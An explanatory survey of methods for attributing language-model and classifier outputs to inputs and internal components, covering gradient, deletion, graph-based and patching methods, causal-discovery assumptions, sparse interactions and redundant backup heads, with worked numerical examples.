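For the function y = ab, the straight line from the baseline (2, 2) to the input (3, 5) is given by a = 2 + α and b = 2 + 3α. The slope with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5 along the line, and a changes by 1, so its attribution is 3.5. The slope with respect to b is a, which averages 2.5, and b changes by 3, so its attribution is 7.5. In this example, the Shapley values are the same.

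The two scores add up to 11, the whole change in output from 4 to 15. This property, *completeness*, holds whenever the function is smooth enough along the line. Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps, so the scores add up only approximately.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and Integrated Gradients usually starts from embeddings of all zeros or from the embedding of a neutral token. The points between this baseline and the actual input correspond to no real words, so this method also has the problem of relying on inputs that never occur.

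### When the output becomes an input

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens generated before it. The text generated so far is therefore both a result of the prompt and an input to the rest of the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe how ContextCite can miss a source when the model's earlier output repeats the information. Suppose a model reads an article that gives a man's year of birth and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite deletes parts of the article but keeps the first sentence of the answer. The model can still work out the age from that sentence, so ContextCite may assign no importance to any part of the article.

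The difference can be large. Suppose the model writes "born in 1990" with probability 0.95 if the article gives the year and 0.05 if it does not. It then gives the age as 34 with probability 0.9 if it has just written "1990", and never otherwise. If the first sentence of the answer, which contains "1990", is kept fixed, deleting the year from the article leaves the probability of "34" at 0.9. If the model rewrites the whole answer after the deletion, the probability falls from 0.855 to 0.045.

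The first comparison gives the direct effect of the article on the age, and the second gives its total effect. The direct effect leaves out any influence the article has through the earlier generated text, just as holding blood pressure fixed would leave out the benefit of a drug that works by lowering it. Most attributions of generated text keep the earlier text fixed so that the analyst can score the original words. If the model writes a new answer, it may phrase the age differently, and someone then has to decide which answers count as the same.

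The problem is greater for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. AT2 can treat those thoughts as sources, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. The scores show which thoughts affected the answer, but not which parts of the prompt led to those thoughts.

### Following influence through the answer

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combine the separate steps in a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE first uses another attribution method, such as Integrated Gradients or deletion, to score how much each sentence of the answer depends on each sentence before it. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. These scores become the weights of arrows in a graph.

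For the answer about the man's age, suppose the prompt gives his year of birth and today's date, and the rescaled scores are:

| Sentence of the answer | Year of birth in the prompt | Today's date in the prompt | First sentence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1990." | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "He is 34 years old." | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The usual approach leaves out the last column, so today's date looks three times as important as the man's year of birth for working out his age. CAGE multiplies the weights along each path from the prompt to the sentence, then adds the products. The year of birth then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and today's date gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

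For a longer answer, let A be the matrix of all the weights. Paths with two arrows correspond to A², paths with three to A³, and so on, so the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has only finitely many terms, because arrows always point from earlier text to later text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how evenly the attributions covered the sentences needed for the solution. CAGE did better than the usual approach in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. But this measure assumes the model relied equally on the sentences a person would use, so an attribution could score badly because it correctly gave little weight to a sentence the model had ignored.

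Their other test is closer to the question. They removed prompt sentences in order of attribution score and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. On the arithmetic problems, CAGE's order did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. On the two other datasets, it also did better in all 40 comparisons for the larger models, by 11% on average.

Because CAGE rescales its scores, the credit for each generated sentence always adds up to 1, and all of it ultimately goes to the prompt. If a model answers from what it learned in training, ContextCite can give every sentence in the prompt a score near zero. CAGE would still divide the full credit among them, so its scores show which parts of a prompt mattered most but not whether the prompt mattered at all.

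Setting negative scores to zero also removes anything that made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative weights made the results worse, because positive and negative effects cancel or grow unstable as they pass along the graph. Multiplying along a path assumes that influence carries through each step, which may be false if a later sentence uses a part of an earlier one that the input did not influence.

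### The Attribution Contract

Before comparing methods of this kind, a reader needs to know what each one explains. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that every attribution should state five choices:

- **The score.** This is the number to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability.
- **What stays fixed.** The model still reads this text, but the analyst does not vary it.
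- **The output.** This may be one token, a sentence or the whole answer.
- **The process.** Most language models write from left to right, but *diffusion* language models start with a blank or scrambled text and fill it in over many rounds.
- **The features that can receive credit.** These may include the model's own earlier words.

Nguyen's main example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely to follow. If "Le chien est" stays fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both attributions come from applying Integrated Gradients to the same model and text. An analyst could also explain the whole French sentence at once by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

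The table describes three methods in these terms.

| Method | What can receive credit | How it treats the answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Parts of the context | Keeps it fixed |
| AT2 | Any earlier text the analyst chooses, including the model's thoughts | Keeps it fixed, or gives it credit |
| CAGE | The prompt | Passes its influence back to the prompt |

Nguyen calls it the *self-attribution fallacy* to conclude that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit went to the model's own words. For example, suppose a model adds a false claim while summarising a document. An engineer finds that the preceding words of the summary received most of the credit for the claim, and decides that the document had nothing to do with it. Nguyen recommends keeping the summary so far fixed and assigning credit only to the document.

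That corrects the engineer's mistake but doesn't fully answer the question. If the model misread the document when writing the first sentence of the summary, and based the false claim on that sentence, the document affected the claim only through the summary. Keeping the summary fixed would hide this effect, just as it hides the effect of the year of birth. The engineer would need to use a method such as CAGE, or edit the document and have the model write the summary again.

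Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words can take. The experiment used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model, and 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset. For each token of the answers, Integrated Gradients divided the credit among all the earlier text. On average, the shares of the absolute scores were:

| Text | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|
| Markers that separate the parts of the conversation | 36% |
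| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Much of the largest share went to a marker at the start of the text. Language models often direct attention there when they have nothing useful to attend to, so a high score for that marker explains little about the content of the answer.

The answers had at most 16 tokens. The model's own share would probably be higher in longer answers, because its own words would make up more of the text before each new token.

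Nguyen then kept the model's earlier words fixed and repeated the attribution. The ranking of the prompt tokens changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. Only about half of the five highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

Changing the score had a similar effect. The rankings of prompt tokens for a token's logit, probability and log-probability had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, even though all three scores seem to measure how strongly the model favours that token. One reason is that a token's probability depends on its competitors' logits as well as its own. A word in the prompt could therefore raise the logit of every colour, including "noir", without raising the probability of "noir". Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients was not very accurate on this model.

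### Complete scores and useful scores

That inaccuracy comes from the model's design. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many small networks, or experts, and a *router* that sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch a token to a different expert. This makes the output jump, but the slopes on either side don't reflect the jump.

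Suppose an output is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when x is above 0.5. Moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, but the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients attributes none of this change to x.

Nguyen measured the missing part as a share of the total change in output, over 60 questions. When the router was free to switch experts, the median was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so taking more steps did not reliably help. When the router kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, the median fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Keeping the same experts makes the scores more complete, but they then exclude the effects of choosing different experts.

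The missing part generally shrank with more steps on a diffusion model, where the discrete choices are made during text generation and stay fixed during attribution. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of the generation process.

The scores were incomplete but still worth keeping, because their order was informative. Nguyen blanked out tokens in order of their scores and found that the original output weakened faster than with a random order for 91% of the tokens explained. In the reverse test, which restored missing tokens, the ranking beat a random order for 78%. Beating a random order is an easy test, however.

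The size of the missing part also only weakly predicted how well the ranking did. Its correlation with the ranking's advantage over a random order was −0.26 for blanking out and −0.22 for restoring. This makes sense because scores can add up to the full change in output without ranking the tokens usefully, for example if the first token gets the entire change and the rest get nothing. Doubling every score in a good attribution would leave the ranking unchanged, even though the scores would no longer add up.

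### Explaining more than one token's score

Before choosing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The Contract treats the choice of score as a matter for the analyst, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer three. All three start with the model's last internal state y, the list of numbers from which it calculates these probabilities. The *Jacobian* Jₜ is the table of slopes that describes how y responds to small changes in the embedding of token t. The influence of that token is

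‖vᵀJₜ‖,

where v is a direction in which y might move. The formula gives the furthest that a small change to token t, of a fixed size, could push y in that direction. One backward calculation gives the influence of every token in the prompt.

Each scope uses a different direction:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen token. In a description of a person, it traced LLaMA-3.2's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".
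- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole set of probabilities most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction that makes the model more or less confident.

Fisher Scope is useful when there are many reasonable next words, because explaining only the logit of the chosen word would ignore the alternatives. Liu and colleagues had LLaMA-3.2 translate Dante. For "mondo", the model strongly favoured "world", and the influence came from that one Italian word. For a phrase with no close English equivalent, the model spread its probability over several openings, and the influence came from several words of the phrase.

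Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the change in the model's probabilities at the original input. It can't use the slope because the change is zero when the input stays the same and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum there and its slope is zero. The model's probabilities determine the curvature without any extra runs.

Liu and colleagues used Temperature Scope to study how the model continues a series of numbers. In a chaotic series with recurring patterns, the model's confidence depended most on earlier stretches that resembled the latest values. In a random walk, which has no such patterns, its confidence depended mostly on recent values.

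In token-removal tests on two datasets and six models, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings. But each scope measures only the size of an influence, so it can't distinguish a word that made the output more likely from one that made it less likely. Each also measures the effect of very small changes to an embedding, so it may not predict what happens when someone replaces one word with another.

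### Attribution without access to probabilities

All these methods need the model's probabilities, attention weights or gradients, but companies often provide only the text of an answer. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train two networks that need only text. The first learns to tell a model's real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, including pairs of fragments. The second learns to select prompt sentences so that, according to the first network, the selected sentences fit a chosen part of the response and the remaining ones fit it badly. Once trained, the second network can attribute a response without running the language model again.

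Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence can fit a response well because both are about the same thing, even if the model would have written the same response without that sentence. A sentence giving the capital of France fits the answer "Paris", but a model that has already learned the capital can give that answer without it. During training, the method can also send shortened prompts to the language model and learn from the new responses. This optional step is the only one that intervenes on the prompt.

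## Deterministic and densely connected networks

An analyst who has a model's weights can record its internal values as well as its output. To find the internal units that carry the effect of the smell sentence, she could run the model on thousands of reviews and apply the screening-off test to the records. But most of the test's results for internal units would be the same for any network.

Any complete layer, such as the last hidden layer in the discussion of Salmon's rule, screens off everything before it from the output. This also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so this screening off can't show which features matter in a trained one.

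The test gives the same result in reverse. The input determines every internal value exactly, so once we know the whole input, no hidden unit adds any information either:

P(output | input, layer) = P(output | layer) = P(output | input).

In most causal chains, chance also affects the middle variable, so the first variable does not screen it off from the last. A network has no such chance between its input and its scores. The input therefore screens off a layer from the output, even though the layer passes on the input's entire effect. (Language models often choose the next token at random, but only after computing its probability, which is the output here.)

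### Dense layers and skip connections

Finding a small set of units that also screens off the smell sentence from the output would be more informative. If two units out of 100 did this, they would be a good place to look for the sentence's effect.

The network's graph makes this unlikely. In a *dense* layer, every unit receives a value from every unit in the layer below. A network with three dense hidden layers of 100 units therefore has 100³, or a million, paths from any one input to the output. If even one unit in each hidden layer is unknown, the path through those units stays open, so to d-separate an input from the output we must know all 100 units in at least one hidden layer.

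A *skip connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so information can also bypass the layer. For example, let h = max(0, x) and y = x + h. Every negative x gives h = 0, so knowing that h = 0 does not determine y. The skip connection adds a direct arrow from x to y, which no set of hidden units can block.

Language models use skip connections throughout. Each layer adds its results to a running total for each token, and later layers read these totals. To screen off everything earlier, we need the totals, not just what one layer added. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the totals for a 1,000-token prompt contain about four million numbers.

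The graph also doesn't show the size of the weights. An arrow with a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a weight of 10, and ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero. Two networks of the same design therefore have the same graph, even if one classifies reviews well and the other has learned nothing. They differ in their equations, which d-separation doesn't use.

### Causes that look independent

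Independence in the recorded values might still be informative, because those values depend on the weights. But we can infer from it that one variable does not cause another only if we assume graph faithfulness, which rules out independence that comes from coincidence or exact dependence. Very simple functions can violate this assumption.

Suppose a classifier reads one of four sentences about a beer's smell. Let X₁ be 1 if the sentence contains "not", X₂ be 1 if it contains "bad", and Y be 1 if the output is "negative".

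| Sentence | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smell is good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The smell is not good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The smell is bad | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The smell is not bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, which logicians write as Y = X₁ XOR X₂. If the four sentences are equally common, the output is "negative" for half of the sentences with "not" and half of those without it:

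P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 0) = 0.5.

"Not" and "bad" are each independent of the output, although adding or deleting "not" reverses the output every time. The PC algorithm begins by removing the connection between any two variables that are independent. Here it would remove every connection, leaving a graph in which neither word affects the output.

Averaging over interventions also misses the effect. Half of the outputs are negative whether an editor adds "not" to every sentence or removes it from every sentence, so the average causal effect is zero. To see what "not" does, she has to compare the outputs with and without "not" for the same adjective.

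Exact balance is unlikely, which is a fair defense of the assumption, but near balance is just as misleading when data are limited. If 51% of the sentences contain "bad", the output is negative for 49% of sentences with "not" and 51% of those without it, so the output is no longer independent of "not". But the analyst would need about 10,000 sentences for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

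### Several sets that screen off the same variables

Exact dependence between units also violates the assumption, as with the smell and taste sentences that always agreed. Suppose unit B always has twice the value of unit A, and all of the input's effect on the output passes through A. Conditioning on either unit then makes the output independent of both the other unit and the input, even if the output uses only A.

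Such dependence is common, because it occurs whenever a layer has more units than the number of values it reads. Let four units compute these sums from two inputs:

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, c = x₁ + 2x₂, d = 2x₁ + x₂.

Any two of the sums determine x₁ and x₂, and therefore the other two sums. Even if the output depends directly on all four, each of the six possible pairs screens off the remaining two units. Many language models have layers with four times as many units as the values they read, which allows an astronomical number of such sets. (Units usually apply a further step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. This discards information, so their final values depend on one another less completely.)

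In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues avoid independence tests by intervening on the weights. They weaken or cut one unit's outgoing connections and measure how the score for a class changes across many images. Working back from the output, they keep the units whose removal lowers the score by a statistically significant amount. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times on image classifiers, reducing the connections to various strengths between 1% and 50% of normal, and report that 98% to 100% of the units appeared every time.

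The selection is therefore stable, but statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect. With enough images, a unit that barely changes the score would pass the test. The method also produces only a list of units, so someone still has to work out what they represent.

### Pixels, neurons and overlapping features

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that pixels are the wrong variables for a causal explanation, because a background or the lighting can change the label even if no single pixel does, and because several features can occupy the same pixels. When they applied LIME and SHAP to a bird classifier, both methods highlighted parts of the bird's body, but neither could distinguish a wing's shape from its pattern.

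Neurons have a similar problem, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated features and one feature can involve many neurons. For example, two neurons might represent praise for the smell as (1, 0), praise for the taste as (0, 1) and a gold medal as (0.7, 0.7). Setting the first neuron to zero would remove the praise for the smell but also distort the representation of the medal. The values (0.7, 0.7) could also mean either a medal or moderate praise for both smell and taste. The analyst therefore has to decide which features there are before asking which of them caused an output.

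### Causal discovery over chosen features

One solution is to let people choose the features. Sani and colleagues start with a table that lists the classifier's output for each image and the features a person has marked in it. They learn a causal graph from this table with FCI, an algorithm related to PC that allows for hidden common causes. Two photographs with the same marked features still have different pixels, so they may receive different outputs. The features therefore don't determine the output exactly, which makes independence tests useful again.

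Hidden common causes matter because the user may leave out a relevant feature. FCI can return four results for a feature:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output |
| Feature ↔ output | A hidden common cause affects both, and the feature is not a cause |
| Feature ∘→ output | The feature is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |
| No connection | The two are independent, at least once we know certain other features |

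Sani and colleagues first tried this on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on horizontal and vertical bars, and they made triangles more likely in images with horizontal bars. Then they left horizontal bars out of the table. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause, and it attributed the link between triangles and the output to a hidden common cause. A method that didn't allow for hidden causes could easily have identified triangles as a cause of the output.

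They also applied FCI to two real classifiers, resampling the data many times to see which results were stable. For the chest X-ray classifier, three findings that often accompany pneumonia, including fluid around the lungs, were stable possible causes of the output, while masses and nodules were not. For the bird classifier, the paper's text lists size, eye colour and bill shape as the most stable causes, but one of its captions lists wing shape and wing pattern.

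These results are harder to assess than those from the simulation, because nobody knows the true causes of either classifier's outputs and the study did not edit images to find them. The X-ray results match what a doctor would expect, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful to the classifier. With only 239 X-rays, a missing connection may also be due to too little data.

The method still assumes graph faithfulness, so it would miss two features that act like "not" and "bad". Sani and colleagues also assume that no feature determines another, and suggest removing any that do in advance. They conclude that this stage may require human judgement, because the automatic methods they considered did not produce features that people could interpret.

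### Attribution to learned internal features

A more recent way to find features is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection. Each pattern is a candidate feature, but someone still has to work out what it means.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rank such features, or other internal components such as neurons and attention heads, by their importance for a task. Each training example pairs a prompt with a similar one that has a different answer. The method works as follows:

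1. It picks a random number k.
2. It runs the model on the first prompt, lets the k highest-scoring components work normally, and moves the others towards the values they have on the second prompt.
3. It adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving the first prompt's answer.

Because k changes at every step, one ranking has to work for subsets of every size. The method intervenes on the components, so it works despite the exact dependence between layers.

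On a public benchmark with four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method had an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how strongly the selected components favour the original answer, relative to how strongly the whole model does. A ranking whose selections matched the whole model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the selected components often favour the answer much more strongly than the model does. The ranking may achieve this by leaving out components that push against the answer, in which case it finds causes of the answer but doesn't describe the model's full computation. Arora and colleagues note that the score can go far above 1, and add a measure of how often the selected components still favour the original answer.

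The ranking applies to a whole task, such as addition, not to a single output. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's values imperfectly, so Arora and colleagues treat the leftover error as one more component with its own score. If that component ranked highly, part of the explanation would be missing. They also note that, because components can combine in complicated ways, a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs.

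### Outputs that a few interactions describe

A densely connected network could depend on its input in an equally tangled way, with every combination of words having its own effect. Several studies have found something much simpler. They measure the *interaction* of a set S of input parts, which is the effect that appears only when all of those parts are present:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

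The sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are present. For two parts, the sum is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. In the earlier example of y = ab with baseline (2, 2) and input (3, 5), the interaction is 15 − 6 − 10 + 4 = 3, which the Shapley rule split evenly between the inputs.

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that the interactions add up to the network's exact output on every masked version of the input. This follows from algebra and would hold even for a random function, because an input with n parts has 2ⁿ interactions and only 2ⁿ masked versions to match. The empirical finding is that most of the interactions are close to zero. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren,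 Gao and colleagues, 2023) and *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), both from the same group, extend this finding to language models.

| Study | Models | Interactions that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Ren, Li and colleagues | Small networks for text, images and tables | 10 to 100 for most networks |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, with 10 words per sentence | About 30 to 50 of 1,024 on average |
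| Zhang and colleagues | Image and 3D-shape classifiers, and language models of up to 14 billion parameters, with 9 or 10 parts per input | 10 to 79 of 1,024 or 2,048 on average |

Zhang and colleagues predicted the outputs on all the masked inputs almost perfectly from the 100 largest interactions (R² = 0.997). The same interactions also recurred across inputs. In photographs of people wearing glasses, a list of 100 interactions covered 83% of those that mattered in a typical image. This recurrence makes it less likely that the interactions are just a convenient way to fit each input separately.

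Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that interactions will usually be sparse if very large sets of parts of the input have no interaction and the average output rises as more parts become visible, without depending too heavily on nearly all of them being present. The average output rose this way for 85% to 90% of the sentences they tested. They also list functions with many interactions, such as one that depends on whether the number of 1s in its input is odd or even.

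The classifier that needs at least 50 warm words is another exception. For a review with 200 warm words, its output jumps from 0 to 1 when the fiftieth becomes visible. Every set of exactly 50 of these warm words therefore has an interaction of 1, and there are more than 10⁴⁷ such sets.

### How far the sparsity depends on the method

Nobody seems to have published a direct challenge to the sparsity findings, but the number of effects counted depends on several choices, including which kinds of effect are used. The studies above build the output from effects that require all the parts in a set, and Zhang and colleagues add effects that require at least one. *SPEX* (2025) instead uses terms that depend on whether the number of missing parts in a set is odd or even. XOR over ten inputs has 1,023 nonzero effects that require all the parts in a set, but it needs only a constant and one odd-or-even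 term.

Researchers also tune their methods to find fewer interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues do this by adjusting the baseline values, and *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adds a step to make the interactions sparser. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that its method finds sparser interactions than the original definition. These choices don't make the descriptions wrong, since the outputs on masked inputs still have to match, but they mean that the number of interactions depends on the method as well as the network.

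The small number of parts is a more serious limit. In the language-model studies, the researchers chose ten words or phrases and measured only the interactions among them. The other words presumably stayed in place, which would make them standing conditions that could not receive any credit.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Berkeley, provides independent evidence on longer inputs. The group used odd-or-even terms for movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, questions about long passages, and captioned images. They masked random sets of parts of the input, trained decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and read the terms from the trees. For the movie reviews and captioned images, about 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full set from the trees did.

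Their predictions were also about 15% to 25% better than those of a LASSO, which, like ContextCite, gives each part a single score. Interactions therefore matter in long inputs, even if relatively few are large. However, random masks hide about half the parts at a time, so a good fit to them is weaker evidence of what happens when a single word is removed from the complete input.

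## Redundant causes and causal chains that do not carry through

Many tests for causes change one thing at a time and measure how much the output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this misleads researchers in two ways. If two components can each produce the same output, removing either one alone changes little, so the test misses both. And if A affects B and B affects the output, A may make no difference to the output, so testing each link in a chain doesn't establish that the first component causes the output.

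### Activation patching

Mueller's main concern is *activation patching*, a common way to test a component inside a language model. Suppose an analyst wants to know which components make a model continue "The manager" with "is" and not "are". She proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the model on "The managers" and records the value of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head.
2. She runs it on "The manager" and measures how strongly it favours "is" over "are".
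3. She runs it on "The manager" again, sets the component to the recorded value, lets everything downstream follow, and measures again.

The change between the last two steps is the component's *indirect effect*. Patching intervenes on an internal variable, and the baseline comes from the second prompt. Other versions *ablate*, or remove, the component by setting it to zero, to its average over ordinary text, or to its value on an unrelated prompt.

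### Components that cover for one another

Suppose two neurons each add 6 to a sum that starts at −3, and the next unit converts the sum z to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With both neurons active, the unit's value is almost 1. Removing one neuron lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. An analyst who tests neurons one at a time and ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both.

Mueller expects such cases to be common because trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. Engineers can train a smaller model to imitate a large one (*distillation*) or delete many of a model's weights (*pruning*) without losing much performance. This is only indirect evidence, since the smaller model may reach the same answers in another way, and the deleted weights may have been useless rather than redundant.

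Experiments that remove a component and measure the others are more direct. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would be an obvious explanation for the compensation.

The best-known example of redundant causes is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three heads help write the correct name, and eight backup heads can take over from them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads. The model's margin for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing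 the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues then removed the three main heads while holding the backups at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so removing the main heads alone understates their effect. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows this kind of contingency, in which the backups are held fixed.

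Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, because the backups contribute little when the main heads take effect. He concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation also occurs beyond sentences about Mary and John, when they removed single heads from models of several families and sizes on ordinary training text. It was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, though it sometimes more than made up for the lost head. One reason is that a language model rescales its running total before the final step, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. However, Gong and colleagues could still identify the backups in GPT-2 small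 when they held the rescaling fixed.

### Backups or counterweights?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that anything switches on when a component fails. They argue that the compensating components were already opposing it, and that removing it releases this opposition.

To test this, they had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values (λ = 1) to their values on a matching statement of the opposite kind (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much other small components contributed to the correct verdict. A backup that switches on would contribute a steady amount until the signal was weak enough, and then more. A component that was responding all along would follow a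 line:

contribution = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ, called a *counterweight*, contributes more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted results at held-out steps, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

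The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more of the main heads, and those backups were already contributing 0.57 logits before any removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that compensation can have several sources at once. When ten heads were removed from the larger GPT-2 XL, the model made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Part of this came from the final rescaling and a group of copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words the model is about to repeat. The other 0.51 logits came from the remaining components.

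For attribution, it matters whether a backup has a detectable effect in the intact model. Removing a counterweight that opposes the output raises the score. A completely dormant backup has no such effect, and Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish it from an irrelevant component. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words for truth and falsity, so their results don't show how common either kind of backup is in general.

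### Removing and restoring

Activation patching can also run in the other direction. The analyst starts with the prompt that gives the wrong answer and restores one component to the value it has on the right prompt. Researchers call the first direction *noising* and this one *denoising*. Suppose two components control an output that is 1 when both work normally and 0 when neither does:

| How the components combine | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one |
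|---|---|---|
| Either is enough ("or") | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary ("and") | 1 | 0 |
| Their effects add | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove this pattern in general. Removal finds all the components of an "and" but not all those of an "or", and restoration does the reverse. They recommend using both, which takes far less computation than testing every set of components. Using both also helps distinguish the two cases, since a component that matters only when restored probably has a substitute.

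*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of removing a component minus the effect of restoring it equals its interaction with the rest of the model, in the sense defined earlier for parts of an input. In the table, the interaction is −1 for "or" and +1 for "and". The backup heads in GPT-2 small have negative interactions, which is why removal gives them low scores. But ranking heads by restoration alone would miss others, such as the heads that detect a repeated name, because those affect the output only when other heads are working too.

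The direction matters more for some pairs of prompts than for others. In GPT-2 small, when the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, removal and restoration ranked the heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). With less similar prompts for the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. The choice of baseline prompt can therefore strongly affect which heads rank as most important.

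### A fact stated twice

The same problem arises with sentences in a prompt. Suppose an email thread states twice that a meeting is on Thursday, and a user asks a model which day the meeting is. The model answers "Thursday" with probability 0.95 if the thread contains at least one of these sentences, and 0.05 if it contains neither. Deleting both lowers the logit of the answer by 5.89. The table shows the results that different tests would give.

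| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete one sentence from the full thread | 0 for each copy |
| Delete random halves of the thread and fit a linear model | 2.94 for each copy |
| Start without either copy and add one | 5.89 for each copy |
| Find the smallest set whose deletion changes the answer | Both copies together |
| Find the smallest set that keeps the answer | Either copy alone |

Deleting one sentence at a time would suggest that the model didn't get the day from the thread. Adding one sentence at a time identifies both copies, but their scores add up to twice the total effect.

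Random deletion, which ContextCite uses, works well here because about a quarter of the shortened threads contain neither copy. The scores add up to the right total, but they would still mislead a user who wanted to know the effect of deleting one copy. The linear model predicts a drop of 2.94, when in fact the answer wouldn't change.

With more copies, random deletion also starts to fail. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, so its average effect halves with each extra copy. With nine copies the effect is 0.023, below the cut-off of 0.04 calculated earlier for ContextCite's penalty, so all nine would score zero. If the number of runs is limited, the method can fail with fewer copies. With five copies, only one random deletion in 32 removes them all, so more than a third of attributions based on 32 runs would never test the model without the fact.

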